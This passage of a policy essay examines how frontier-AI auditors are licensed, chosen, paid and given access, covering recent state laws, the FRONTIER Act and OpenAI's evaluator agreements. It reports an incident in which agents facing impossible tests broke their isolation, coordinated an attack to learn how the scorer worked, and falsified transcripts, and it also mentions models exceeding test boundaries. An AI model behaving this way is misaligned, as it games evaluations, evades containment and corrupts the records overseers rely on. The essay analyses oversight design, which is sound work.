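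The version that became law in September 2026 is much weaker. According to CalMatters, the state's Government Operations Agency must begin work on selecting and regulating IVOs by January 2028. It must also report its working groups' findings to the legislature. Each designated IVO must report annually, starting no sooner than a year after its designation. Developers don't have to hire an IVO. The law could still be useful if customers and other governments can learn from it which auditors the state considers competent, but it gives a developer that fears an adverse finding no reason to take part.

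AB 1405's register does less, because a place on it says little about the quality of an auditor's work.

Illinois's SB 315 guarantees auditors some customers by making yearly audits compulsory from 2028, whereas California has created ways to recognise auditors without guaranteeing them any customers. The two laws could complement each other, since a developer could hire a California-designated IVO for its Illinois audit if the IVO met Illinois's requirements.

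### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed licensing scheme is in the U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July as H.R. 9925. As of December 2026 it had not become law, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January unless both chambers pass it first. The sponsors could reintroduce it, so its clauses are worth reading as a model for later bills.

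The sponsors' June draft left licensing to the states. The FRONTIER Act gives it to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its two kinds of audit depend on the developer's size:

- A **large** developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. It must publish a safety framework, follow it and hire an outsider every year to check that it does.
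- A **very large** developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must do all this and also hire a licensed IVO, which judges whether the framework and the developer's practices are good enough.

Commerce could raise these thresholds but not lower them. If cheaper training methods let a smaller company build an equally dangerous model, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

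An IVO would report at least every six months, and sooner if new information overturned an earlier conclusion. Its reports would go to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it will respond, and the IVO another seven to say whether the response is adequate. If the IVO found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use. Disobeying the suspension could bring fines of up to $10 million a day.

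The table compares these two audits with the two versions of SB 813.

| | SB 813, 2025 version | SB 813, 2026 law | FRONTIER Act: yearly compliance audit | FRONTIER Act: IVO assessment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who licenses | State attorney general | Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | Nobody, but the auditor must be competent | Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Who picks the auditor | Developer, if it wants a certificate | Developer, if it wants an assessment | Developer | Developer, from licensed IVOs |
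| Who pays | Presumably the developer | Presumably the developer | Developer | Presumably the developer, which hires the IVO |
| What the auditor judges | Whether models meet the certifier's requirements | Risks posed by an AI system or model | Whether the developer follows its own framework | Whether the framework and practices are adequate |
| What follows an adverse finding | Loss of the certificate and the legal protection | No duty on the developer | Publication, and fines of up to $1 million a day for breaching the framework | Recommendations; an emergency order if the danger is imminent |
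| How an auditor loses its licence | Designation expires after three years unless renewed | Agency develops the criteria | No licence to lose | Under Secretary must revoke it on any of six grounds |

Of the two assessments in the last two columns, the easier one has stronger enforcement. Adverse findings in a compliance audit can lead to fines. The IVO has the harder task of judging whether the developer's precautions are good enough, but the bill doesn't explicitly order the developer to carry out its recommendations. The developer must only say what it has done or intends to do. Commerce has to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", which could close this gap. Otherwise a developer could accept every criticism in an IVO's report, change little and face no fine until the danger became imminent.

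The IVO's standard would also be hard to apply. Under the bill, a developer's precautions are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model will bring $300 billion in benefits, while a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of damage. The model passes only if the chance of a catastrophe is below 3 percent. In the earlier insurance example, four clean years at five developers were compatible with an annual risk anywhere from zero to 14 percent. Two honest auditors could easily disagree about such a model, and its developer could hire the more optimistic one.

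Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to decide how much risk to accept, and private regulators to work out how to stay within that limit. The FRONTIER Act leaves much of the decision about acceptable risk to the IVO. Commerce could take over much of that decision, since it approves each IVO's methods and sets minimum requirements for assessments. It could publish a maximum acceptable risk and tell auditors what evidence they need to support a risk estimate.

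### Would auditors compete on leniency?

Fathom wants competing independent verification organisations (IVOs) because no single organisation knows the best way to test a frontier model. It cites OpenAI's advice to evaluators that a model's abilities depend heavily on the software, tools, memory and budget around it, so testing the model alone is like "crash-testing the engine, not the car". Competing auditors have a reason to find such weaknesses in one another's methods. In Fathom's version of the scheme, developers volunteer for verification to earn a signal that customers trust.

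Scholl argues that IVOs would do the least the government allows and compete on speed and cost, since "[a]nything else is bad business". He adds that some customers might prefer a model with a minimal audit, because its developer would be concentrating on useful features. Much of the harm from a disaster would fall on people other than those customers. If he is right about them, Fathom's signal will discipline developers less than Fathom hopes.

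Like Hadfield and Clark, Scholl expects auditors to compete on cost once they meet the required quality. But they disagree about whether a government would enforce that quality. Scholl doubts it would, given how governments have treated the big accounting firms.

Several clauses in the FRONTIER Act would help hold auditors to a standard. The Under Secretary has to find every element of an applicant's plan adequate before licensing the applicant. An IVO loses its licence if its methods become obsolete, or if it departs from its plan in a way that damages its work, so it couldn't send fewer people than it promised. The Under Secretary sees each report as soon as the developer does, so the developer could still argue over drafts but couldn't negotiate the conclusions of the finished report.

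The Under Secretary could also order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. The Gujarat reform included such re-checks, but the bill sets no minimum number, so an underfunded office might do almost none. The bill ties developers' registration fees to the cost of running the registration system, so supervision of the IVOs would depend on the money Congress provides each year.

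The revocation rules might even push auditors to be harsh. An IVO loses its licence if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate precautions, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy. It could protect itself by listing every weakness it could think of, with a remedy for each. That would counter the incentive to be lenient, but a serious danger might be item 140 on a list of 200, where both the developer and the Under Secretary could miss it.

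Other clauses in the U.S. House of Representatives bill make Scholl's worry more serious. The developer chooses its IVO, and nothing in the bill stops it from switching to another after a critical report. The bill bans payments that depend on the result of a yearly compliance audit but has no such ban for IVOs, so Commerce would have to add one to its conflict-of-interest rules.

The bill also shields a licensed IVO from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Victims could sue only for death or serious physical injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence of wilful misconduct. The shield is sensible in one respect, because an evaluator with $10 million in assets could never cover the damages from a catastrophe and might refuse to take a licence if it were liable for them. But Hadfield and Clark blame the failure of the credit rating agencies partly on a similar shield from liability.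 The FRONTIER Act also sets no fines for an IVO that misrepresents its findings, so the main punishment would be losing its licence.

Scholl also objects that assigning auditors at random would remove the pressure to be lenient but destroy the competition that is supposed to produce better methods. That goes too far. Random assignment removes competition to please the developer, but auditors can still compete on quality if they are paid for accuracy, as they were under random assignment in Gujarat. Accuracy pay would, however, be harder to use for frontier AI.

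Competition between methods might bring less benefit than Fathom hopes. Hadfield and Clark imagine seven companies that regulate facial recognition, some by auditing the training data, some by running statistical tests and one by asking a jury of ordinary people whether the results are fair. If each developer hires only one of these companies, only one method is used to check its system. The public would gain more from the variety if developers had to change methods from time to time, or if a second auditor with a different approach did the re-checks.

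### Who gets a licence

A licensing office can fail by admitting auditors that are too close to the industry, or by admitting too few. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly built system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". This could happen if the industry captured the licensing office. Developers have a strong interest in who gets a licence. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary no fixed term, and the Commerce Department also promotes American AI companies. A company that wanted lenient audits wouldn't need to influence every auditor if it could persuade the department to license only agreeable ones. Expert panels would advise on granting and revoking licences, which would help if they published their advice, but the bill doesn't require them to.

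Before it grants a licence, the office must find that the applicant has demonstrated its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry". Fathom similarly promises auditors who are "fully independent from industry". Neither phrase means much without a definition, and AEF-1, the evaluators' own voluntary standard, shows that a definition can leave out a lot. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that AEF-1's check on employment misses recent jobs with a developer, past consulting and pending job offers. He also objects that the standard doesn't expressly bar control by a competitor, that it is too lenient about relatives and friends, and that an evaluator's donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies.

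In his invented example, a founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves and sets up an evaluation organisation. Their father funds the organisation through his charity, and the siblings have also asked him to invest in the company. While the founder is evaluating the company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary. Commerce could ban each of these links. But a ban on every past tie would bar the same experts from private auditors as from a government body. It would make more sense to ban current financial ties and job negotiations outright, and to apply recusal rules to older ties.

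Few organisations could apply for a licence. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) described the field as still new, with few organisations in it. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that developers were still turning to a handful of small groups, mostly nonprofits. Koivula and Tlaie note that many assessors are small, which makes them vulnerable to becoming financially dependent on the companies they assess.

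Strict licence requirements would keep the number of auditors low. An applicant under the FRONTIER Act has to describe its tests, its procedure for recommending corrections, its plan for keeping up with the technology, its subcontractors and the qualifications of its staff. A large consulting firm has staff who specialise in writing such documents, but a ten-person research group doesn't. The bill would let an IVO subcontract parts of an assessment, so a small group of biology specialists could run the biology tests without a full licence. The group would still have to meet the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality.

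Amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a piece in an opinion newsletter, compares the danger to a bridge inspection system in which only three firms qualify and every appointment takes nine months. It credits the bill's sponsors with noticing the problem. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office would report every year on the number of IVOs, whether they can meet demand, what keeps others out and how independent they are. Those reports would be valuable, but Congress would have to act on them. The bill is less of a risk to new developers than to new auditors, because even the compliance audit applies only to companies that spend at least $1 billion.

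A shortage of auditors could leave developers' safety frameworks without a licensed assessment while the bill blocks new state audit requirements. The duty to hire an IVO begins a year after Commerce first licenses one with room for a client, so if Commerce never licensed any, the duty would never begin. But even before the first IVO is licensed, the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. This ban would probably block the Illinois audits, though California's two laws might survive because they mainly regulate auditors. Developers would still face the yearly compliance audit, but no licensed body would assess the quality of their frameworks. Congress could fix this by having the ban on state audits take effect only when IVO assessments begin.

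The Center for Democracy and Technology also fears that assessments might ignore the harms that affect people most. The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes over $1 billion of damage. If a model gave fatal medical advice to 1,000 people on separate occasions, each death would probably count as its own incident, and an IVO would have no duty to examine the problem. A narrow definition keeps the auditor's job manageable, but a ban on state audit laws is harder to justify because it stops states from requiring audits to cover more harms.

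Even a well-chosen auditor depends on what the developer's staff will tell it. The FRONTIER Act entitles an IVO to timely access to a developer's staff and unredacted records. This is much stronger than the access evaluators now negotiate for themselves, under a balance of power that NPR describes as lopsided. But employees also have to feel safe enough to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn of 2026, and that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this and says they violated its rules on handling sensitive information. One of the fired employees says former colleagues are now afraid to speak to outsiders. The bill has no clause to protect employees who talk candidly to an IVO.

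### Revoking one licence out of three

Suppose three licensed auditors serve five developers. Auditors A and B have two clients each, and auditor C has one. A re-check then shows that auditor A made a serious error: it certified that only 12 people could copy the weights of a client's best model, when 900 could.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary would have to revoke A's licence if she found that A had broken its plan badly enough, or that the models it verified were not adequately protected. Hadfield and Clark would also let a government suspend a licence or attach conditions to it. The bill lists only revocation, though Commerce's rules might add other sanctions. Making revocation mandatory is meant to make the threat credible, but the Under Secretary still decides whether to make the finding, and she can delay it if revocation would cause chaos.

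To estimate the disruption, suppose each developer has one serious fault a year and a competent auditor finds 80 percent of them. Auditor A finds only 30 percent, and auditors B and C need six months to hire enough people to take on A's two clients. If the regulator revokes A's licence at once, those clients have no auditor for six months. It could instead keep A working for those six months, supervised by government inspectors who raise its success rate to 50 percent, and revoke the licence when B and C are ready.

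| Decision | Faults missed at all five developers, months 1–6 | Months 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| Leave A in place | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Revoke at once | 1.3 | 0.5 |
| Supervise A for six months, then revoke | 0.8 | 0.5 |

On these invented figures, revoking the licence immediately causes more missed faults at first, but by the tenth month it has prevented more than it caused. If B and C needed 18 months to hire, reaching that point would take almost two and a half years, and an official who expected to be blamed for any disaster in the meantime might well just warn A. The auditors would know this, and in the earlier example honest work paid only if they expected revocation in more than a third of detected cases.

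Immediate revocation would also put A's clients in legal trouble. A very large developer without a licensed IVO can owe up to $1 million a day, and the bill gives no grace period when an auditor loses its licence. The attorney general could choose not to sue, but it would be better if the law gave developers a fixed time to find a replacement.

The first revocation would show that the regulator is serious, but it would also make the remaining two auditors' licences safer. B and C would know that the regulator could hardly revoke another licence, because that would leave one auditor for all five developers.

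A limit on market share can leave a developer without an auditor. If no auditor may serve more than two of the five developers, B and C can take only four between them. The market needs four auditors to keep all five developers covered after the loss of any one. But four auditors would average little more than one client each, and an auditor with one client could lose all its audit income by offending it.

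Some of the harm from A losing its licence could be avoided. B or C could hire the A employees who had done good work. The regulator could bar the individuals responsible instead of the whole firm, if the law let it license people as well as organisations. Under the FRONTIER Act, an IVO has to keep its supporting material for at least five years, and the Under Secretary can demand it. If she could pass it on to A's successors, they wouldn't have to start from nothing.

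The most useful precaution would be a small group of government auditors who could take over when a private auditor's licence lapses, as English councils do when a private building inspector closes. Covering A's two clients would take two ten-person teams, which would cost $8 million a year at the $4 million per team assumed earlier. The rest of the time, the government auditors could re-check the private auditors' work, so that the regulator learned about a bad auditor before a disaster happened.

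## Choosing and paying the auditor

A licence determines who may audit a developer, but not who gets the job, on what terms, or who pays. Developers currently decide most of this themselves. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company invites outside experts to test its models and sets out the terms on confidentiality and publication. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists METR's past assessments and marks most of them as partnerships with the developer. The exceptions are assessments of DeepSeek and Qwen models, whose weights anyone can download.

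Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release. An evaluator that finds this too short can decline the invitation, but then it learns nothing about the model until the release.

An evaluator may accept limits on what it can publish in return for access, as METR did when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. OpenAI supplied the finished model, a version without its guardrails, and the model's unedited chain of thought. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve its post before publication. An evaluator who needs such approval has a reason to soften its wording without being asked, even if OpenAI never refuses it.

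### The Hugging Face inquiry

METR's best-known work for a developer followed the attack on Hugging Face in July. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. OpenAI then announced that METR would assess how the models had behaved.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their investigation in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, up from an initial two, and OpenAI later invited them back twice. METR took no fee, but it needed the $400,000 of free credits because there was far too much evidence for three people to read: 1.2 million entries from a message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work, most of them extremely long.

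AI agents therefore did most of the reading. They produced over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The Next Web reports that Greenblatt called the exercise a "slop-vestigation". Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University criticised the "completely inadequate human time" spent on it.

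The inquiry still found out a lot. OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. Perhaps 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be attacked that way, so many agents had impossible tasks and began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

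The Decoder had described the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they could already produce the answers but expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI apparently hadn't built that check. The investigators also found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts, as experiments. Auditors who plan to rely on a developer's logs need to know that agents may be able to falsify them.

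Most of the gaps in the inquiry came from its terms. OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had asked for. The questions didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a broader pattern or whether OpenAI had responded well. Leaving out the broader pattern looks more serious now. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro.

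OpenAI also decided what the investigators saw. It selected the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of intrusion. After the investigators pointed out the gaps, it gave them a set of 1,196, chosen by a simpler rule. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had closed to its own researchers too. OpenAI also limited how fast they could use their free credits, though it raised that limit tenfold during the inquiry. OpenAI was generous on several of these points, but the investigators had no right to anything it provided.

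OpenAI could redact anything non-public from the report. It allowed 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. Its comments also led to changes in structure, emphasis and tone. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from redactions they describe.

They also say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls on drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but their account is unusually direct evidence that an auditor can feel pressure from the company it examines even when it takes no fee, because it wants to be invited back.

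### Promises of access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon promised evaluators "employee-like access". The White House accord, which included a clause on outside auditors, followed later that month. CNBC (2026) reported that nobody had settled how to fund the evaluators, what they could see or whom they would report to.

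The argument for embedding evaluators within the developer is that testing only the finished model is too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a model can do damage inside the company long before release, for example by interfering with the training of its successor. Many risks also depend on the developer's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier. It also argues that evaluators need the same access as employees.

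OpenAI had already tried something like this over the summer. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, each sent one researcher to examine OpenAI's system for monitoring agents. The researchers saw internal code and documents and spoke to some technical staff. They were always escorted and worked on OpenAI devices that never left the building. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, they found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public received a broad summary. The evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

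On 16 November, OpenAI announced its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares two of these agreements with the three earlier arrangements.

| Arrangement | Time and access | Contact with staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Finished model, a version without guardrails, and chain of thought | OpenAI updated its answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
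| Hugging Face inquiry, July–August | Six days on site; messages and transcripts that OpenAI supplied | Nine researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information; the authors could say whether this mattered |
| METR and Redwood on monitoring, July–August | Three weeks; internal code and documents | Some technical staff | Broad summary; no independent disclosure of redactions |
| Apollo Research, from November | Six people for four months; selected models, checkpoints and training data | Staff whom OpenAI authorises; Apollo can suggest names | Two reports; Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions |
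| Transluce, from November | About six weeks; selected models, OpenAI's own alignment tests and safety documents | Researchers whom OpenAI approves in advance | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

Apollo has the best publication terms in the table. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to explain the limits of its work essential to the deal. OpenAI may withhold some information from Apollo but has agreed not to hide data just because they are unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

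Employees' statements are harder to publish. Apollo can use them only if OpenAI formally confirms them or Apollo can establish them independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend. If OpenAI declines to confirm this and Apollo can't find a record of it, readers will learn that OpenAI refused to confirm something and how the refusal limits Apollo's conclusions, but not that the system was switched off.

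METR's November agreement covers misaligned behaviour in one training run, OpenAI's largest so far to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR proposed. Goodfire's researchers will monitor training runs and help debug them, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own staff. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi writes that this looks a lot like contract work, and that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. Apollo's project comes closest to an audit, because it tests four specific claims about OpenAI's models, including the claim that training did not reward them for subverting their controls.

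Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees at all (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before they discuss anything substantive. Someone with a complaint about a safety test might well give up at that point. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

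OpenAI's dismissal of three employees in October put their former colleagues in a more delicate position. OpenAI says the three breached its information rules, but two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, say they were dismissed over their contacts with outside evaluators. Thezvi reports that all three had been closely involved with METR's inquiry and that they consider the November terms a retreat from Altman's promise. Balesni says that in his last week he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access, and that no colleague could explain why this was necessary after what Altman had said. OpenAI says it remains committed to embedding outside assessors. An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right, but whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who are unsure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less.

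Anthropic gives its evaluators, who come from Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, employee-like access. Amodei has argued that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control by the company, according to an opinion piece in Financial Express. But Anthropic pays Accenture directly, which it justifies by the urgency of the work, and Accenture also does other business with Anthropic. OpenAI pays METR nothing, but gives it less access than Altman promised. Both companies choose their own evaluators.

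### Where the money comes from now

METR announced in August that it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. It employs fewer than 50 people full time. At an assumed $400,000 each per year, 50 people would cost $20 million a year, so the commitments would last about three and a half years. An organisation with that much money can afford to turn down a bad offer from a developer, but the investigators at OpenAI still worried about future invitations.

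METR says it takes no money from AI companies' employees either, but other donors may have the undisclosed stakes in developers that Bak-Coleman complained about. Evaluators could easily remedy this by publishing the names of large donors with any stake in developers. Koivula and Tlaie object to relying on donations because the money is unpredictable and insufficient for a larger industry.

Investors are paying for some of the growth instead. Vals AI, the for-profit company that raised $40 million in August, has grown from eight employees to roughly 30 this year. Its investors will eventually want revenue. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators that depend on the big developers for income could "start rubber-stamping stuff" to keep it. Fathom has its own interest in oversight, since it promotes licensed auditors and helped draft the FRONTIER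 Act.

Whoever pays also needs to plan for accidents during testing. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that two outside testing partners had identified incidents in which its models went beyond the intended boundaries of a cyber evaluation. OpenAI attributed the incidents to how the tests were configured and controlled, combined with how capable recent models have become, and added that some of these tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure what it can do. That explanation doesn't settle how blame should be divided between tester and developer. A contract should specify who builds the containment, who monitors it and who compensates third parties if it fails. Otherwise a small testing firm could owe more than it is worth, and victims would have to work out whom to sue.

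### Taking the choice away from the developer

Two proposals would stop developers from paying their auditors directly. Koivula and Tlaie want developers to pay into a common fund that selects and pays the assessors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, finance new ones and assign them to audits.

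The first decision is whether developers have to pay. The clearinghouse would rely on an opt-in fee, and the common fund would start with the Frontier Model Forum's members. A voluntary scheme is quicker to set up because nobody has to pass a tax. But if five developers pay equal shares and one withdraws after a critical report, the fund loses a fifth of its income, and every auditor knows why. This puts the same kind of pressure on auditors as direct payment by a client, though it is weaker. A compulsory levy avoids this problem, but the cuts at the PCAOB show that a government can still restrict the funding of a body that depends on one. Setting the rate in law for several years at a time would help.

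Koivula and Tlaie suggest charging each company 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025 they expected this to raise about $10 million to $50 million from each leading company. The amount would grow automatically as developers built more. But a developer that rents its computers has little capital spending of its own, so it would pay little. Basing the charge on computing power used, whether rented or owned, would fix this.

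Koivula and Tlaie would have an independent nonprofit run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society and initial money from the Frontier Model Forum. Since the Forum represents developers, its role should end there. The Federation of American Scientists prefers a federal body. It argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, so Congress should have them supervise private auditors instead of doing the technical work themselves. That makes sense for the testing, but it doesn't protect the clearinghouse itself, where an official under political pressure could steer a difficult developer towards a harsh auditor or a favoured developer towards a lenient one.

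A random draw would make such steering harder, provided that the body publishes its rules and the list of eligible auditors beforehand. Suppose there are five accredited auditors, but two have recently worked for the developer and a third is advising one of its competitors. The draw is then between the remaining two, so the developer can't choose its auditor but knows it will be one of them. If only one auditor is eligible, the body should appoint it openly and have a second team re-check more of its work than usual. The Gujarat scheme combined assignment with adequate fees and re-checks, so a clearinghouse that only assigned auditors would be copying just part of it.

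Koivula and Tlaie would also replace an assessor after a set period, as the UK requires for the auditors of listed companies. The length of that period should depend partly on how long a new team takes to become useful. If a team needs two months to learn how a developer works, it would spend about 17 percent of a one-year term learning, but only about 4 percent of a four-year term. Terms at different developers should end in different years so that the developers don't all have new assessors at once.

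Limits on auditors' other work have to cover more than consulting. Accenture's commercial relationship with Anthropic is the obvious case, but Goodfire raises other concerns. An evaluator that helps to debug a training run and later reports on the resulting model is partly judging its own work. The Information also reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. A rule could bar appointed auditors from selling services to the developer, helping to build the model under audit, or negotiating a job with the developer or the sale of their firm to it during the appointment and for a year or two afterwards. Developers could still hire firms like Goodfire to improve their models, but couldn't count them as auditors.

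The last requirement is a fixed right to publish, agreed before anyone knows the results. Financial Express outlines a version in which the evaluator controls its technical conclusions, while the developer can correct errors, supply more evidence and point out details that would create a credible security risk. An independent reviewer with security expertise then decides what to leave out, and the published report records the conclusion, the reason for each redaction and any serious disagreement. In the Hugging Face inquiry, OpenAI itself acted as the reviewer. The developer's comments also need a deadline, perhaps 14 days, or the developer could delay a report until after the model's release. The public body should receive the full version of any findings too dangerous to publish.

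These measures don't help if a company can punish people for talking. Koivula and Tlaie propose giving assessors a protected channel for reporting interference and penalizing companies that retaliate. Extending the same protection to employees who answer an appointed auditor's questions would make sense after the dispute at OpenAI.

### A budget for 300 auditors

If the fund employed or paid for 300 auditors at $400,000 each a year, including overheads, the total would be $120 million a year, or $24 million for each of five developers. The figures in this example are invented unless a source is given. For a developer with $50 billion in yearly revenue, $24 million is about 0.05 percent. For one that had just reached the FRONTIER Act's "very large" threshold of $5 billion in revenue over three years, it would be about 1.4 percent of average yearly revenue.

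Equal shares therefore burden smaller companies more. The table compares equal shares with a levy of 0.08 percent of revenue, which would raise the same total from five hypothetical developers.

| Developer's yearly revenue | Equal share | As a share of revenue | Levy of 0.08% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 billion | $24 million | 0.04% | $48 million |
| $50 billion | $24 million | 0.05% | $40 million |
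| $30 billion | $24 million | 0.08% | $24 million |
| $8 billion | $24 million | 0.3% | $6.4 million |
| $2 billion | $24 million | 1.2% | $1.6 million |

A levy on revenue is easier for the smallest developer to afford, but it makes the fund depend heavily on the largest. If the largest developer's revenue halved, the fund would lose $24 million, enough to pay for 60 auditors. The fund would need a reserve, or the power to raise the rate the following year.

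Computing may cost more than salaries. The Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 of credits for three people over six days, or roughly $22,000 per person per day. If each of the 300 auditors used credits at that rate for 20 days a year, computing would add $133 million, bringing the total to about $253 million, or $51 million per developer. Most audits would probably need less, because few involve reading a thousand long transcripts in a hurry. But a fund that budgeted only for salaries would soon be asking developers for free credits.

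Free computing power is less of a problem if developers can't set the terms. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already calls for developers whose models could pose systemic risks to give outside evaluators free access for testing, according to Fortune (2026). A law could go further by letting the public body set how much computing power each developer supplies, and at what speed. Developers would then pay part of their levy in kind, and a strict auditor would get as much computing power as a lenient one.

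Hiring is a tighter constraint than the budget. Three hundred auditors is 60 for each developer, ten times the size of Apollo's team at OpenAI, and more than six times METR's entire staff. A fund that collected $120 million in its first year would have trouble spending it well. It could begin with 60 or 80 people and spend the rest of the money on training, test methods and secure computers.

### What money can't buy

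Even with $120 million, METR could not have questioned the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. METR also could not have investigated whether the behaviour was part of a pattern, because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover that question. If a clearinghouse chose the auditor at random, the auditor would face the same limits unless it had a legal right of access. An opt-in scheme can make access a condition of joining, but a developer that dislikes the condition can decline to join.

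The auditor's right of access would have to be specific, because Altman's phrase "employee-like access" turned out to be open to many interpretations. The right could cover models the developer uses only internally, interviews with anyone the auditor picks, and internal messages about the subject of the audit. A developer should also have to preserve the models and logs involved in an incident until the auditor has examined them. The FRONTIER Act would give licensed auditors a right of access to staff and unredacted records, and the European Commission can already demand documents and access to models.

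Developers have reason to be careful, because an evaluator who works with several of them learns secrets that each would like to know about the others. Companies have reportedly worried that evaluators might pass these secrets to rivals. The restrictions in OpenAI's agreements include escorts and devices that stay in the building, which protect secrets but leave the auditor free to look where it likes. They also include a list of approved employees, which lets the company influence what the auditor finds out. A law could allow the first kind of restriction and forbid the second.

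It would also have to specify what happens when a developer refuses. Under Apollo's terms, Apollo can tell the public that OpenAI declined to confirm something, but the refusal has no further consequence. A stricter rule would send the dispute to the independent reviewer within a few days. If the reviewer saw no good security reason for the refusal, the auditor would record an adverse finding on that point, so that a developer would not benefit from withholding a bad record.
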